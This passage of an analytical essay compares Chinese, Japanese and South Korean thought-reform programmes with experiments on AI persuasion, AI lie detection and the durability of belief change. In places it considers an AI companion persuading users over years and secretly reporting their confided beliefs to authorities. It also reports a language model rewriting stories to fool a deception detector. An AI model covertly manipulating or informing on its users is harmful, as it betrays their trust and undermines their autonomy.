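A programme of conversion needs changes in belief that carry over to new questions, so that a person who has accepted the Party's view of landlords also accepts its view of a strike next year. A small study suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real and then discussed them with a persuasive AI, in three phases over a month. The AI improved their accuracy by 21 percent on the items they discussed. On new items without its help, they were 15.3 percent less accurate at the end of the month than at the start, so they had apparently learned the AI's answers but not how to judge items themselves.

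This is bad for education and only partly reassuring about control. People who can't apply a doctrine themselves would make poor cadres, but they might keep coming back to ask what to think.

In another experiment, the persuader's style may have mattered more than repetition. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four animated characters or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. All four characters immediately led people to pick greener products in a mock shop. Two months later, after one further session, 287 people returned, and only those who had talked to a beluga whale still clearly differed from those who had no conversation. The whale did not do significantly better than the other characters, so its lasting effect may be due to chance.

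### Years with one companion

No study has tested years of daily conversation with a system that remembers the person and pursues one aim. According to *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), controlled trials of chatbot use typically last weeks, and the longest it describes lasted twelve weeks. Total exposure is also small. Five minutes a day for 28 days adds up to two hours and twenty minutes, less than Hu would have had in one morning.

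Longer studies exist, but they don't assign people at random or measure convictions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI about their well-being and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. A persuader that needs three years would lose many of its subjects unless it could stop them from leaving.

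That leaves extrapolation from short conversations, which is close to useless here because the result depends so heavily on how the effects accumulate. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of one conversation had shrunk to 1.9 points by the follow-up. If every conversation added another 1.9 points, 53 conversations would move a person from one end of the scale to the other. If each added half as much as the one before, two years of daily conversations would add up to less than 4 points.

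Short experiments may exaggerate what a companion could do. Researchers pay participants for their attention, choose the subject and usually measure the result straight away, whereas people at home can change the subject. Participants had also hardly thought about many of the policies in these experiments, and they may give up opinions about them more easily than a religion.

But short experiments could also miss the most effective methods. In nine minutes, a persuader can't earn someone's trust, or start with claims they already accept and raise the difficult ones a year later. It also can't change their life outside the chat. An AI companion could encourage a lonely user to attend a local political party meeting, where new friends would take over the persuading, but an experiment that ends with the conversation wouldn't measure that.

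A trial could randomly assign people to have 1, 10 or 100 conversations about the same issue and measure their views six months after the last one. This would be much more informative about *r* than another large study of single conversations. Participants would have to be willing to let an AI try to change their political views for three months, and the hardest people to persuade would probably decline.

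## Telling sincere belief from performance

Researchers testing AI persuasion can ask participants whether their views changed, since participants have little to gain from lying. Prisoners who want to go home have a strong reason to lie, so their captors have to judge belief from outward signs. In the Chinese prisons, the main sign was the confession. Schein notes that captors usually used it, along with the cell chief's reports, to judge how far a prisoner had reformed. Some Westerners repudiated their confessions as soon as they got out.

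Rewarding a sign of belief makes it less informative. Suppose at first only sincere converts weep when they confess. If officials start releasing people who weep, other prisoners will learn to weep too, and the officials will need another sign. Hu Wei-han saw something similar at the revolutionary university. According to Lifton, students' eagerness to reveal themselves seemed to matter more than anything they revealed, and study groups challenged each other to match their confessions. At one mass meeting, a student told an audience of 3,000 that he had spied for the Japanese, stolen from his company and violated a neighbour's daughter, and then thanked the government for making him a new man. The other students felt they might as well confess their own, milder sins.

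### Captives who acted

The economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of pretence *preference falsification*. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes him distinguishing a person's private preference, which they would express under no social pressure, from the public preference they convey to others. People falsify when they choose a public preference that differs from their private one. This misleads the other captives as well as the captors. A student with doubts at the revolutionary university was surrounded by apparently enthusiastic classmates and had no safe way to find out how many were acting.

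Hu himself was acting by the end. He had come to hate the Communists and worried that he would reveal this by talking in his sleep. The cadres sensed that he was holding something back, but they attributed this to "individualism" and told him he could go far in the Party. He had to denounce his father in his final thought summary, and the cadres accepted his argument that his father's kindness to the peasants was even more reactionary than other landlords' cruelty because it made the ruling class harder to overthrow.

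The most elaborate deception in Lifton's book took place in a prison cell where six Europeans studied together in English, alongside eight Chinese prisoners. In the early months, when a German doctor whom Lifton calls Bauer was their unofficial leader, they would read a Communist text for a few minutes and then discuss philosophy, science and religion while still looking studious. Father Vechten, a Dutch priest who led them later, had them make big accusations against themselves and back them up with small facts. For example, a man might call himself a reactionary because he took too long in the bathroom. The Europeans pronounced "people" normally when they meant actual people, and as a mock-French "pee-pul" when they meant the Party's idea of them.

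Father Benet, a French Jesuit and the most theatrical of the six, did worse. He confessed to sexual misdeeds, some of which he seems to have made up, and voiced incorrect opinions so that he could repent of them. The others called him a marvellous actor, but both Europeans and Chinese came to distrust him because he was too convincing, and the Chinese prisoners nicknamed him "the fox". So reformers can learn to discount a perfect performance, and captives then do better if they act less dramatically.

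Schein thought it was usually impossible to hide one's feelings in a Chinese study group, because the members competed to expose each other. The Europeans found it easier because they had allies in the cell and could slip in words from languages that their Chinese cellmates didn't know. Lifton found no other group like theirs among his Western subjects. Vincent, who was alone among eight reformers, would have found it much harder to keep up an act. But Schein also mentions defectors who said that people went through study and self-criticism only superficially, so the groups can't always have exposed pretence.

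### Why a fairly good test passes mostly actors

Suppose a camp holds 1,000 people, of whom 100 have truly converted. The officials have a test of sincerity that correctly classifies 70 percent of converts and 70 percent of everyone else.

| | Pass as sincere | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True converts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Of the 340 people who pass, only 70 are sincere, or about 21 percent. The test wrongly passes only 30 percent of the unconverted, but they so outnumber the converts that most of the people who pass are insincere. If only 4 percent of the camp had converted, as in Lifton's follow-up, about 9 percent of those who passed would be sincere. With 10 percent converted, the test would have to be right almost 99 percent of the time for 90 percent of those who pass to be sincere.

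A fail is much more reliable than a pass, since 95 percent of the people who fail are unconverted. But an official who assumed that nobody had converted would be correct for 90 percent of the people in the camp without testing anyone.

Repeating the test would help if its mistakes were random. In that case, 34 converts and 24 others would pass all three rounds, so most of those who passed would be sincere, although the officials would have wrongly failed two-thirds of the converts. In practice, the mistakes are probably not random, because someone who fools an official once will probably fool him again.

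The test would also become less accurate with use. If passing it gets people released, the unconverted will try to learn what the officials are looking for. Once they can pass 60 percent of the time, only about 11 percent of those who pass will be sincere, which is hardly better than picking people at random.

### How well people and machines detect lies

Most people are bad at spotting lies. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments with more than 24,000 judges and found that the judges were right about 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* reports about 59 percent accuracy for trained forensic professionals. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people can reach around 70 percent with structured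 methods, such as scoring how detailed a statement is.

Software does slightly better than that. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 3,653 models that classify written or transcribed statements as true or deceptive. Average accuracy was 74.4 percent. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a verdict, did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical methods. Smaller language models, which researchers often train specifically for the task, did about 3.5 points better than the statistical methods.

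The literature search for that review ended in March 2025, so it leaves out the current generation of models. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) also found that prompting worked poorly. Language models made about 39,000 judgments, some of them with psychological theories of lying to consult, and were right 54.6 percent of the time. The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy but much more on how often the models judged statements to be true, which was 32 percent of the time with one theory and 88 percent with another.

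In the imaginary camp, if an unaided official judged sincerity correctly 54 percent of the time, about 12 percent of the people who passed would be sincere. Software that is right 74.4 percent of the time would roughly double that share, to about 24 percent, but about three-quarters of those who passed would still be unconverted.

Even this is probably too optimistic, because the software learned from much easier cases. About 42 percent of the reports in the review by Loconte and colleagues dealt with fake reviews, and another 16 percent with past experiences. The review lists personal opinions and feelings among the subjects that need more research. The closest match to a false confession of faith is an older study in which people wrote about abortion and the death penalty, giving either their real opinion or a false one. Simple software identified the false opinions with 65 to 70 percent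 accuracy. These writers had to pretend only for a short text, with nothing serious at stake.

Some studies did involve people with strong reasons to lie. About 8 percent of the reports used transcripts from real trials. But researchers usually infer who lied in a trial from evidence such as the court's decision, which may be wrong. Nobody seems to have tested a lie detector on people who had spent years hiding what they believed.

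Detectors may also lose their best clues when the subject is belief. People can sometimes recognise a false story partly because memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and places than invented ones. "I support the Party" doesn't describe an event, so it has no such details to check. A detector could learn other clues from examples, but officials would first need statements from people they knew to be sincere, and if they could identify those people, they would not need the detector.

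### Reading faces

In 2021, a software engineer told the BBC about fitting police stations in Xinjiang with cameras meant to recognise emotions. The scientific basis for such systems is weak. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people's faces do not reliably show what they feel. For example, people scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when concentrating. Expressions also vary between cultures and situations, so a system trained on actors' posed faces may do badly on a tired prisoner.

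Some researchers see more regularity in facial expressions. In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse six million videos and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But this was an average over millions of clips, and officials would need to know what a particular person feels.

Even a perfect reading of someone's emotions would not establish what they believe. A sincere convert may be terrified of the official questioning him, and a sceptic who has given the same speech a hundred times may only be bored. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) describes nonverbal behaviour as among the least informative signs of lying, despite what most people think.

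### Years of private conversation

A long record of someone's conversations seems more likely to reveal what they believe than a single interview or a picture of their face. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), language models inferred people's politics from their posts on Reddit and a debating site, and were substantially more accurate when they combined many posts by the same person. An AI companion might have thousands of messages, including some sent late at night or just after a family argument. But the people in this study were writing openly on public forums, many of them to argue for their views.

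Private chats may also contain little about politics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had a chatbot infer users' political views from its conversations with them, and had the users rate its guesses. In one sample answer, the chatbot described the user as pragmatic and focused on evidence, which most people would probably accept as true of themselves. In another, it said it had no basis for a guess.

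The most useful messages would be those people wrote before they had any reason to hide their views. The Chinese prisons had no measurement of what people believed before the persuasion started, and these messages could supply one. A state could use them to find committed Catholics, for instance. But if a Catholic now praises the Party, the state can't tell from his old messages whether he has changed his mind or learned to pretend.

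Answering that question would require new messages, and people write differently when they expect officials to read them. The novelist Zhang Xianliang, who spent 22 years in and out of Chinese camps, started a diary in a camp in July 1960. The New York Review of Books quotes the first entry, "Capital construction: hauled dirt clods", which was as much as he dared to write. An official who found the diary would have learned very little about Zhang.

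An AI companion could learn more from people who didn't know it reported on them. Chinese prisons used human informers this way. A Catholic prisoner once tricked Father Benet into hearing his religious confession in the cell, which was forbidden, and then denounced him for it. An AI could inform on millions of people, but if the authorities punished many of them for what they had confided, others would work out where the information came from. The authorities could learn more by keeping the reporting secret and using it only to measure how many people had really converted.

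### Better detectors and better actors

One objection to all of these tools is that people can use a better detector to become better actors. An experiment by Pfründer and colleagues supports this. Their software could distinguish true personal stories from invented ones 78 percent of the time. They gave people a story that the software had classified correctly and with confidence, and asked them to rewrite it to try to change the verdict without changing the story's meaning. People had up to ten attempts, and after each one they saw the new verdict and how confident the software was.

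The 223 people analyzed got 53 percent of the invented stories past the detector, in a task that typically took 26 minutes. Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, got 91 percent past it. In the reverse task, the model made only 4 percent of true stories look false, while people managed 52 percent. So a language model could greatly help someone who wants to sound sincere, if they can use one in private.

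A prisoner would not usually see a score after every sentence. Even if officials kept the detector's verdicts secret, prisoners would notice who went home and what those people had said. They would learn more slowly than the participants in the experiment, but they would have years to practise and a much stronger reason to succeed.

The reformer may not need to worry about this, because someone who acts flawlessly for years may come to believe the part, or at least keep playing it out of habit. Some of Lifton's cases support this. Kallmann, the German merchant who later ran criticism sessions for his children, was one of the six Europeans. He decided that he could convince the officials of his guilt only if he really felt it. Under Benet, the men were expected to keep up their enthusiasm even among themselves, and some began to lose track of what was an act. Hu said he was "so accustomed"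 to the Party's vocabulary that he felt chained, and that he could no longer tell which parts of the doctrine he believed.

Hu Ping writes in *The Thought Remolding Campaign of the Chinese Communist Party-state* (2012) that he and his contemporaries did not dare to doubt Mao, so they never did, and they took their lack of doubt for belief. He also thinks that pride can keep people committed to a position they first adopted under pressure. Around 1980, Chinese newspapers debated whether truth depends on social class, as the Party had taught. Some old scholars defended the Party's view, although at least one had argued against it when he was young. A former student of that scholar told Hu Ping that the man had already reversed himself once and would be embarrassed to do it again.

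However, Hu Wei-han's hatred of the Communists grew during the months he was hiding it. Benet, the most committed performer in the cell, bitterly criticised the Communists after his release. Lifton thought Benet did this partly to deny how much they had influenced him, but this theory could explain almost any behaviour. Experiments don't settle the question either. The students in the 39-laboratory replication shifted their views slightly after writing one essay, but no experiment has made people act out a belief for years.

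First-hand accounts probably understate how often acting turns into belief, because people who have come to believe their part no longer think of it as acting. They may also overstate it when the speaker wants an excuse for having given in. Hu Ping mentions a Beijing professor who welcomed the Communist army in 1949 and later recalled feeling uneasy at the time. Hu is inclined to trust such memories but admits that people often project their present feelings onto the past.

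## What remains after the pressure ends

A captive can fake conversion well enough to fool his cellmates and probably a lie detector, but he has much less reason to keep pretending once he is home and safe, so what people say after release is the best evidence of whether a programme converted them. By that measure, thought reform has done badly so far. Only one of Lifton's 25 Westerners was still convinced three to four years later, and Cheng Dongxiao put the relapse rate among Falun Gong practitioners at 70 to 80 percent.

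The test is flawed because people rarely go from pressure to no pressure. They usually go from a place that rewards one opinion to a place that rewards another, as Schein's American subjects did. Ideally, we would ask people what they believe in a place where neither answer could hurt them. Japan, South Korea and China all ran large programmes whose subjects later gained some freedom to speak, though never quite enough to make either answer safe.

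### Japan's communists before and after 1945

In 1925, Japan made it a crime to organise against the imperial system or private property, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Police made nearly 65,000 arrests of leftists under this law between 1928 and 1942, according to government figures in Lyons's *From Marxism to Religion* (2019). Many of the prisoners were students from middle-class families, and the state did not want to lock them all up for a decade. It offered them parole if they would make a *tenkō*, or "change of direction".

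Prison chaplains, nearly all of them Shin Buddhist priests, did most of the work of changing the prisoners' minds. At a conference in 1931, officials decided that the prisoners' sense of justice was valid and that only their understanding needed correcting. Prisoners had to learn that social evils come from human evil, so the remedy was to improve oneself. The chaplains preached to them in groups, talked to them individually about their families, and gave them a short list of approved books, which they read over and over in solitary confinement. Each prisoner then had to write a detailed account of their change of heart. The chaplains were gentler than the police and guards, who tortured some of the same people.

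Kojima Yuki, a young party member, gave up the party's secrets under interrogation and felt guilty for betraying it. When her mother sent her a parcel of clean clothes, she began to feel guilty about abandoning her family instead. A prison chaplain brought her Buddhist books, which she read as widely as she had once read Marx. She had become a communist because she worried about people who couldn't afford bread. She now wrote that this worry was "completely resolved", because a poor person who lived meekly and peacefully could have no difficulties. After her release she intended to live as an ordinary woman and stay out of politics. But chaplains picked her statement to circulate among other prisoners, so it is better evidence of what they wanted than of what they usually achieved.

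Recantations became common after June 1933, when Sano Manabu and Nabeyama Sadachika, two Communist leaders serving life sentences, renounced the party and declared their support for the Japanese military. By the end of July, 548 other prisoners had recanted. Willard Price's 1934 newspaper article *Japan's Recantation* gave much higher figures. It reported that 27,000 of some 36,000 arrested communists had recanted at once and gone free, and that all but 800 of the roughly 3,000 whom prosecutors indicted had recanted since. These figures are rough. The government had recorded about 53,000 arrests of leftists by the end of 1933, and a recantation made on the day of arrest may have been little more than a promise to stay out of trouble.

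Price thought most of the recantations were sincere because students had taken up communism as a fad and had not sincerely believed in it. He based part of this argument on a supposed Japanese readiness to die for one's convictions, which is very weak evidence. But the rest fits the stability explanation, since someone who joined a movement for excitement doesn't have to change any deep value to leave it. Hayashida Shigeo, a Buddhist writer who refused to recant in prison, thought instead that people recanted for better treatment and an early release.

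The Japanese state also asked for less than the Chinese Party did. A recanter could satisfy it by dropping politics and looking after their family, which is how most people live anyway. The chaplains wanted more. They circulated a collection of recantations whose preface called a mere switch of political sides "horizontal" and ranked it well below a "vertical" conversion, which came through religious experience.

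The pressure continued after release. A 1936 law created 22 probation offices to watch paroled recanters, and 23 of the first 38 full-time officers came from the prison chaplaincy. By 1942 there were 2,888 recanters on supervised parole. Any who stayed away from communism in those years may just have been careful.

A better test came in October 1945, when the American occupation ordered Japan to abolish the law and free its remaining political prisoners. Some recanters went straight back to the left. The writer Nakano Shigeharu, who had recanted in 1934 to get out of prison, rejoined the Communist Party before the end of 1945 and soon represented it in parliament. Sano and Nabeyama opposed communism until they died. Some other well-known recanters returned to the left and others didn't, but we can't tell from famous cases what share of the thousands of ordinary recanters went back.

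By then the incentives had also reversed. The left was growing fast, and Communist leaders who had spent eighteen years in prison without recanting were released as heroes. A recanter who wanted to join them had a strong reason to say he had never meant it. This makes Sano and Nabeyama more informative than Nakano, because they kept their new opinions after those opinions stopped being useful. But the Communists were unlikely to welcome back the two men whose statement had wrecked the party, so they may have had little choice.

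### South Korea's prisoners

South Korea took over the practice from Japan, its former colonial ruler. The government used it on captured guerrillas, North Korean agents and, later, left-wing students and academics. After a military coup in 1961, prisoners who wanted parole had to renounce communism in writing and pledge loyalty to the South. Officials sometimes sent relatives or clergy to persuade them but mostly relied on pressure, according to *South Korea's Conversion Policy against Leftist Prisoners* (Kim, 2025). More than 12,000 prisoners had reportedly recanted and gone free by 1970.

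We know almost nothing about what those 12,000 people went on to believe. South Korean officials seem to have put little faith in such statements. They kept watch on former leftists who had formally renounced communism. In the early days of the Korean War, the state executed tens of thousands of civilians, many of whom it had already enrolled in an organisation for reformed leftists.

In 1973 the government set out to break the prisoners who still refused to recant. It recruited gang members among the inmates and offered them parole for beating the holdouts. An estimated 60 percent of the holdouts gave in between 1973 and 1975. *After decades behind bars, N. Korea loyalists still seek repatriation* (Park, 2025) reports that their number fell from about 400 to just over 200, which is closer to half. Official records attribute 77 deaths between 1966 and 1989 to the conversion work, including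 deaths from torture, suicide, hunger strikes and force-feeding. Prison staff also extracted recantations from men on their deathbeds. A 1975 law allowed the state to keep detaining people who had served their full sentences but had not recanted.

Some of the men who gave in had refused for twenty years, despite the lectures and family visits. The arguments for capitalism were no better in 1973. The main change was the level of violence, so most of the men who signed probably did so without changing their beliefs.

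Some South Korean prisoners who had signed recantations later disowned them. In September 2000, after a summit between the two Koreas, the South sent the North 63 long-term prisoners who had never recanted. (Kim dates this to 2001.) In early 2001, around thirty former prisoners who had signed declared their recantations void because violence had produced them, and asked to go too. Chong Sun-taek, who had also signed in prison and later withdrawn his statement, died in Seoul in 2005 while still waiting to go. The government then sent his body north. But many of these people had homes or families in the North, and may have wanted to return for that reason rather than because they were still communists.

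Nearly 200 prisoners never signed anything. By the end of 2000, 94 of them had served an average of 31 years. Ahn Hak-sop, a squad leader in the North Korean army, was captured in 1953 and released in 1995. He turned down the chance to leave in 2000 because he wanted to keep campaigning against American troops in the South. In August 2025, aged 95, he walked onto a bridge leading towards the North, leaning on other people, and said he wanted to be buried in the North. He and five others have asked the government to let them go there. Officials interviewed all six that month but had not reached a decision by September 9.

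Kim argues that coercion often strengthened the prisoners' convictions. This may be true, but the holdouts' persistence can't prove it, because anyone whose convictions weakened under torture would probably have signed. The prisoners left after thirty years would be exceptionally committed even if torture had weakened the average prisoner's beliefs. South Korea's experience shows that decades of extreme pressure can fail completely with some adults. It shows much less about skilled persuasion, which the prisons hardly tried.

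### Chinese intellectuals in 1957

China's university teachers went through thought reform in 1951 and 1952, and many of them published long self-criticisms. About five years later, Mao invited criticism of the Party under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom". Students protested the loudest, but their teachers' response is a better test of whether thought reform lasted, because the teachers were older and had gone through a campaign designed for them.

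The sociologist Fei Xiaotong had written approvingly of his own thought reform around 1950. In March 1957 he published an essay comparing the mood among intellectuals to early spring, when a warm day can turn cold again. He wrote that some suspected the invitation was a trap to collect their opinions for use in the next campaign. In a speech on June 1, Chu Anping, the editor of a national newspaper, complained more bluntly that the Party treated the whole country as its own property and put one of its members in charge of every office, however small.

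Few of the critics attacked socialism itself. Mostly, they wanted the Party to share power, obey its own laws and stop putting ignorant officials in charge of experts. Many of them had favoured some kind of socialism before 1949, and those who did not would have been reckless to admit it even that spring. Fei's essay is evidence that people felt far from free. Thought reform may have won the critics over to socialism, so that they were loyally asking the Party to live up to its promises, but their criticisms alone do not establish this.

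The published speeches also may not be fully reliable. The Party's newspapers printed many of them as evidence against the speakers, and Ge Peiqi, a lecturer whom the *People's Daily* quoted as saying that the masses might one day kill Communists, insisted that the paper had distorted his words.

In June the Party turned on its critics, and it eventually labelled more than 550,000 people "rightists". Fei told the national legislature in July that he admitted his guilt to the people. Within a decade he had written in praise of his reform, voiced his colleagues' doubts, and recanted. His statements followed what the Party would tolerate so closely that they are poor evidence of what he believed at any point. The outcome was also discouraging for the Party, because teachers who had gone through an intensive campaign still had a long list of complaints five years later and stopped voicing them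 only when the Party threatened them again.

### The Japanese prisoners at Fushun

The best counterexample to this record is a group of Japanese war criminals, many of whom left Chinese custody with new beliefs and reportedly kept them for the rest of their lives. In July 1950 the Soviet Union handed China 969 of the roughly 600,000 Japanese it had captured at the end of the Second World War. The 969 ranged from generals and senior officials to ordinary soldiers. China held them in a prison at Fushun, in the northeast, and about 140 other Japanese at Taiyuan.

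Premier Zhou Enlai ordered the staff not to beat or insult the prisoners, or let any of them die or escape. The prisoners ate rice while their guards, some of whom had lost relatives to the Japanese army, ate sorghum. At first the prisoners were defiant and had plenty of time for board games. Later the staff had them study and write down what they had done in China. Most admitted very little because they expected to be executed for anything they confessed. In 1954, while prosecutors were collecting statements from victims, an officer described his own atrocities to the assembled prisoners and asked for punishment. Many others then confessed.

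Two years later, Chinese courts tried 45 men and sentenced them to between 8 and 20 years. The government executed no one, sent the other 1,017 home without a trial, and had released the last of the 45 by 1964.

In 1957 the returnees founded an association, and its members spent the next 45 years telling the Japanese public about the murders, rapes and medical experiments they had carried out. Two of them, Kaneko Yasuji and Suzuki Yoshio, testified about rape before a people's tribunal in Tokyo in December 2000, more than four decades after their release. The association disbanded in 2002 because its members were too old to continue.

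No other programme comes close to this. These men had gone home to a capitalist country allied with the United States, where employers and police treated them as brainwashed and nationalists called them liars. They gained nothing obvious by describing their crimes to strangers. At least dozens of them were lasting converts by the standard that one of Lifton's Westerners met.

However, we don't know what share of the men kept their new views. Only some of the thousand or so spoke in public, and those who privately decided that it had all been propaganda had little reason to say so. We also don't know how the Soviets chose the 969. These men had spent five years in Soviet camps before reaching China, and political activists in those camps had already worked hard to change Japanese prisoners' views, so Fushun may have received men whose old loyalties were weakening.

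The content of the new belief probably mattered a lot. Charles Vincent had to confess to being a spy, and he could drop the idea once nobody was shouting at him. A soldier at Fushun who had bayoneted a farmer would remember the killing for the rest of his life without any pressure. The prison got him to stop excusing it as following orders and to think about the farmer's family. He may always have had the values that led him to condemn it, and suspended them during the war. If so, Fushun fits the stability explanation better than it first appears to.

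There is some evidence that the men had changed their minds about the war more than about communism. In the 1960s, the association split in two over Mao's Cultural Revolution and did not reunite for about twenty years, but members on both sides continued to condemn what the Japanese army had done.

The good treatment fits the coercion explanation. Many of the Japanese whom the Allies imprisoned as war criminals came out believing that they were victims of the winning side's justice. The men at Fushun had expected death, received a pardon, and often said they were grateful for it. But they were still prisoners, and until 1956 none of them could be sure that he would live, so we can't call their reform voluntary. The case also fits the scarcity explanation, since the prison staff worked on them for six years. The association may also have done much to maintain their new beliefs. Its members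 met regularly, shared a reputation that cut them off from other veterans, and would have lost their closest friends if they had changed their minds.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

Experiments can measure how long changes in opinion last much more cleanly than studies of prisoners can, because a control group shows what would have happened anyway. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to everyone who had taken part in their British experiments. In the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people rated the same policies again 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

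The table shows their results alongside those of two other follow-ups. Effects are relative to a comparison group and are in percentage points unless marked SD (standard deviations). Standard deviations measure a shift relative to how much people's answers usually vary.

| What the persuader argued | Delay | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, for a British policy | 5–10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
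| Human, for a British policy | 5–10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| AI, against a conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | 16.8 | No significant change | About 100% |
| AI, in favour of social media | 3 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD | 60% |

The AI's remaining effect was small but clearly above zero, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This was mainly because the AI's initial effect was larger. The results don't show that people hold on to an AI's arguments for longer, because, allowing for chance, the AI may have kept anywhere from 3 to 26 percent of its initial effect, and the humans anywhere from nothing to 26 percent.

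The effect on behaviour disappeared too. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people from the charity experiment a new £1 bonus, typically about four and a half months after their conversation, and asked how much of it they would donate. Talking to the AI had originally raised donations by 21 pence, but those who had done so no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who had only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear would probably not still be doing it months later. That is a good argument that the 1.9 points that survived reflect persuasion, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that vanished, some of which may have been politeness.

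### Why conspiracy beliefs stayed down

The conspiracy result is the most impressive of the four. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence for about eight minutes. In the first of their two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed a neutral topic with the AI, and it was still at the new level ten days and two months later. About 14 percent of people did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

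The delay may explain part of the difference from the policy experiments, since nobody measured the conspiracy believers after ten months. But the policy effects also seem to fade faster. In their 2025 experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that only around 40 percent of the effect remained after one month.

A likely reason is that a conspiracy theory depends on particular claims. Someone who thinks a photograph proves the Moon landing was staged may give up the theory when an AI explains the shadows, and nothing in daily life is likely to make the photograph convincing again. By contrast, the news keeps bringing new arguments about taxes or immigration, which can change a person's opinion again. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports the idea that most of the effect comes from the information. A single message tailored to the person's evidence, with no conversation,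 lowered belief by about 10 points relative to the control group, compared with 12.5 for a full dialogue.

If this is right, the result is less useful to a thought reformer than it looks, because the facts supported what the AI argued. They also supported the staff at Fushun on the main question, but not Vincent's judge.

The effect was also much weaker on beliefs that mattered more to people. Among those who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, the conversation lowered belief by only 5.8 points.

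Attempts to find a lasting effect on new questions have had mixed results. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued with people who suspected a conspiracy behind the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months later, when police found another gunman, the odds that these people thought the truth would stay hidden were about half those of the control groups. The researchers repeated the experiment after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, this time specifying the follow-up analysis in advance. About a month later, the conversations had lowered general belief in conspiracies by about 3 points, but had made no detectable difference to what people believed about a more recent attack on a church in Michigan.

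Velez and colleagues ran the social media experiment as a side test before their eight weeks of hidden persuasion. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. After three weeks, the difference between the groups was 60 percent of its original size. This is fairly good persistence for one assigned conversation, because people use social media every day and can judge it for themselves, but three weeks is a short time.

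### Comparing minutes of chat with years of captivity

The AI's 14 percent and Lifton's 4 percent measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that chatbots are already ahead. Lifton's figure is the share of people who were still convinced, while the AI's is the share of an average shift that was left. An average shift of 1.9 points could mean that everybody moved by 1.9 points, or that 2 people in 100 moved by 95 points and nobody else moved. Only the second would be anything like conversion, and the first is probably much closer to what happened.

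Reversals after an experiment and after imprisonment also have different causes. When a participant's rating drifts back, she has probably forgotten the arguments or heard better ones. When a prisoner's statements change back, he may have stopped believing them or may never have believed them. A rapid reversal after release is therefore strong evidence that the prison produced compliance, whereas a rapid reversal after an experiment is better evidence of forgetting.

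A prisoner has also acted on his supposed beliefs. Hu Wei-han denounced his father, and Sano helped to destroy his own party. Such acts make it painful to admit that one was wrong, and they can drive away friends who might have persuaded the person to return to his earlier views. Participants in the experiments only moved a slider in an online survey, for example from 40 to 53, and lost no friends by doing so. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well a belief would last once someone had lost something by acting on it.

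In another way, the studies make the persuader's task too easy. Participants cared little about many of the policies, and they could accept a new view of them without changing anything else in their lives.

Despite their differences, both kinds of evidence show that people return to something near their old opinions when they go back to their old surroundings and the persuader is gone. The AI experiments met both conditions by design, because participants never left home and their conversation with the chatbot ended after about 15 minutes.

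### A persuader that goes home with the prisoner

Jane Darrow's new convictions began to weaken within three months of her release, during long talks with a sceptical friend. Her cellmates were on the other side of the world and could not argue back. An AI companion that knew her whole history in prison could have answered the friend's arguments when she repeated them to it each evening.

Earlier programmes tried to stay in contact with people after they went home, but staff were expensive and usually unwelcome. Japan used tens of thousands of volunteers to supervise parolees of all kinds. In Cheng's province, home visits from officials made even converted people uncomfortable. The Fushun association did much better, probably because its members wanted to see each other. An AI companion might be more like the association than the officials if the person liked it for other reasons.

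The AI and the former prisoner would still have to talk about the doctrine. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which found that about 5.75 percent of American conversations with the chatbot touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A former prisoner might bring up his beliefs more often than that, especially if the people around him kept challenging them. But an AI that raised the doctrine uninvited every evening could become as tiresome as the official with his holiday visits.

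With a companion like this, asking people what they believe a year after release would no longer test whether they had been converted. If they still held the new beliefs, they might have really changed, or a short conversation every few days might have been restoring beliefs that kept fading.

Calling every belief of the second kind fake would be too strict. Many religious people would probably lose some of their faith if they moved to a town with no church and no other believers, and we don't usually say they were never converted. But a congregation contains many people with their own opinions, while a single company or government could decide what every copy of the companion argues and change it overnight.

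Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by stopping the persuasion. They might give several hundred volunteers an AI companion that argues for some position for a year, then switch a randomly chosen half, without telling them, to a version with the same personality and memory that no longer raises the subject. If the two halves still agreed with each other six months later, and both differed from a control group whose companion had never argued for anything, the change would have lasted without continued persuasion. This design removes only the argument and keeps the friendship, which no government did when it released its prisoners.

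## How far adult values can change

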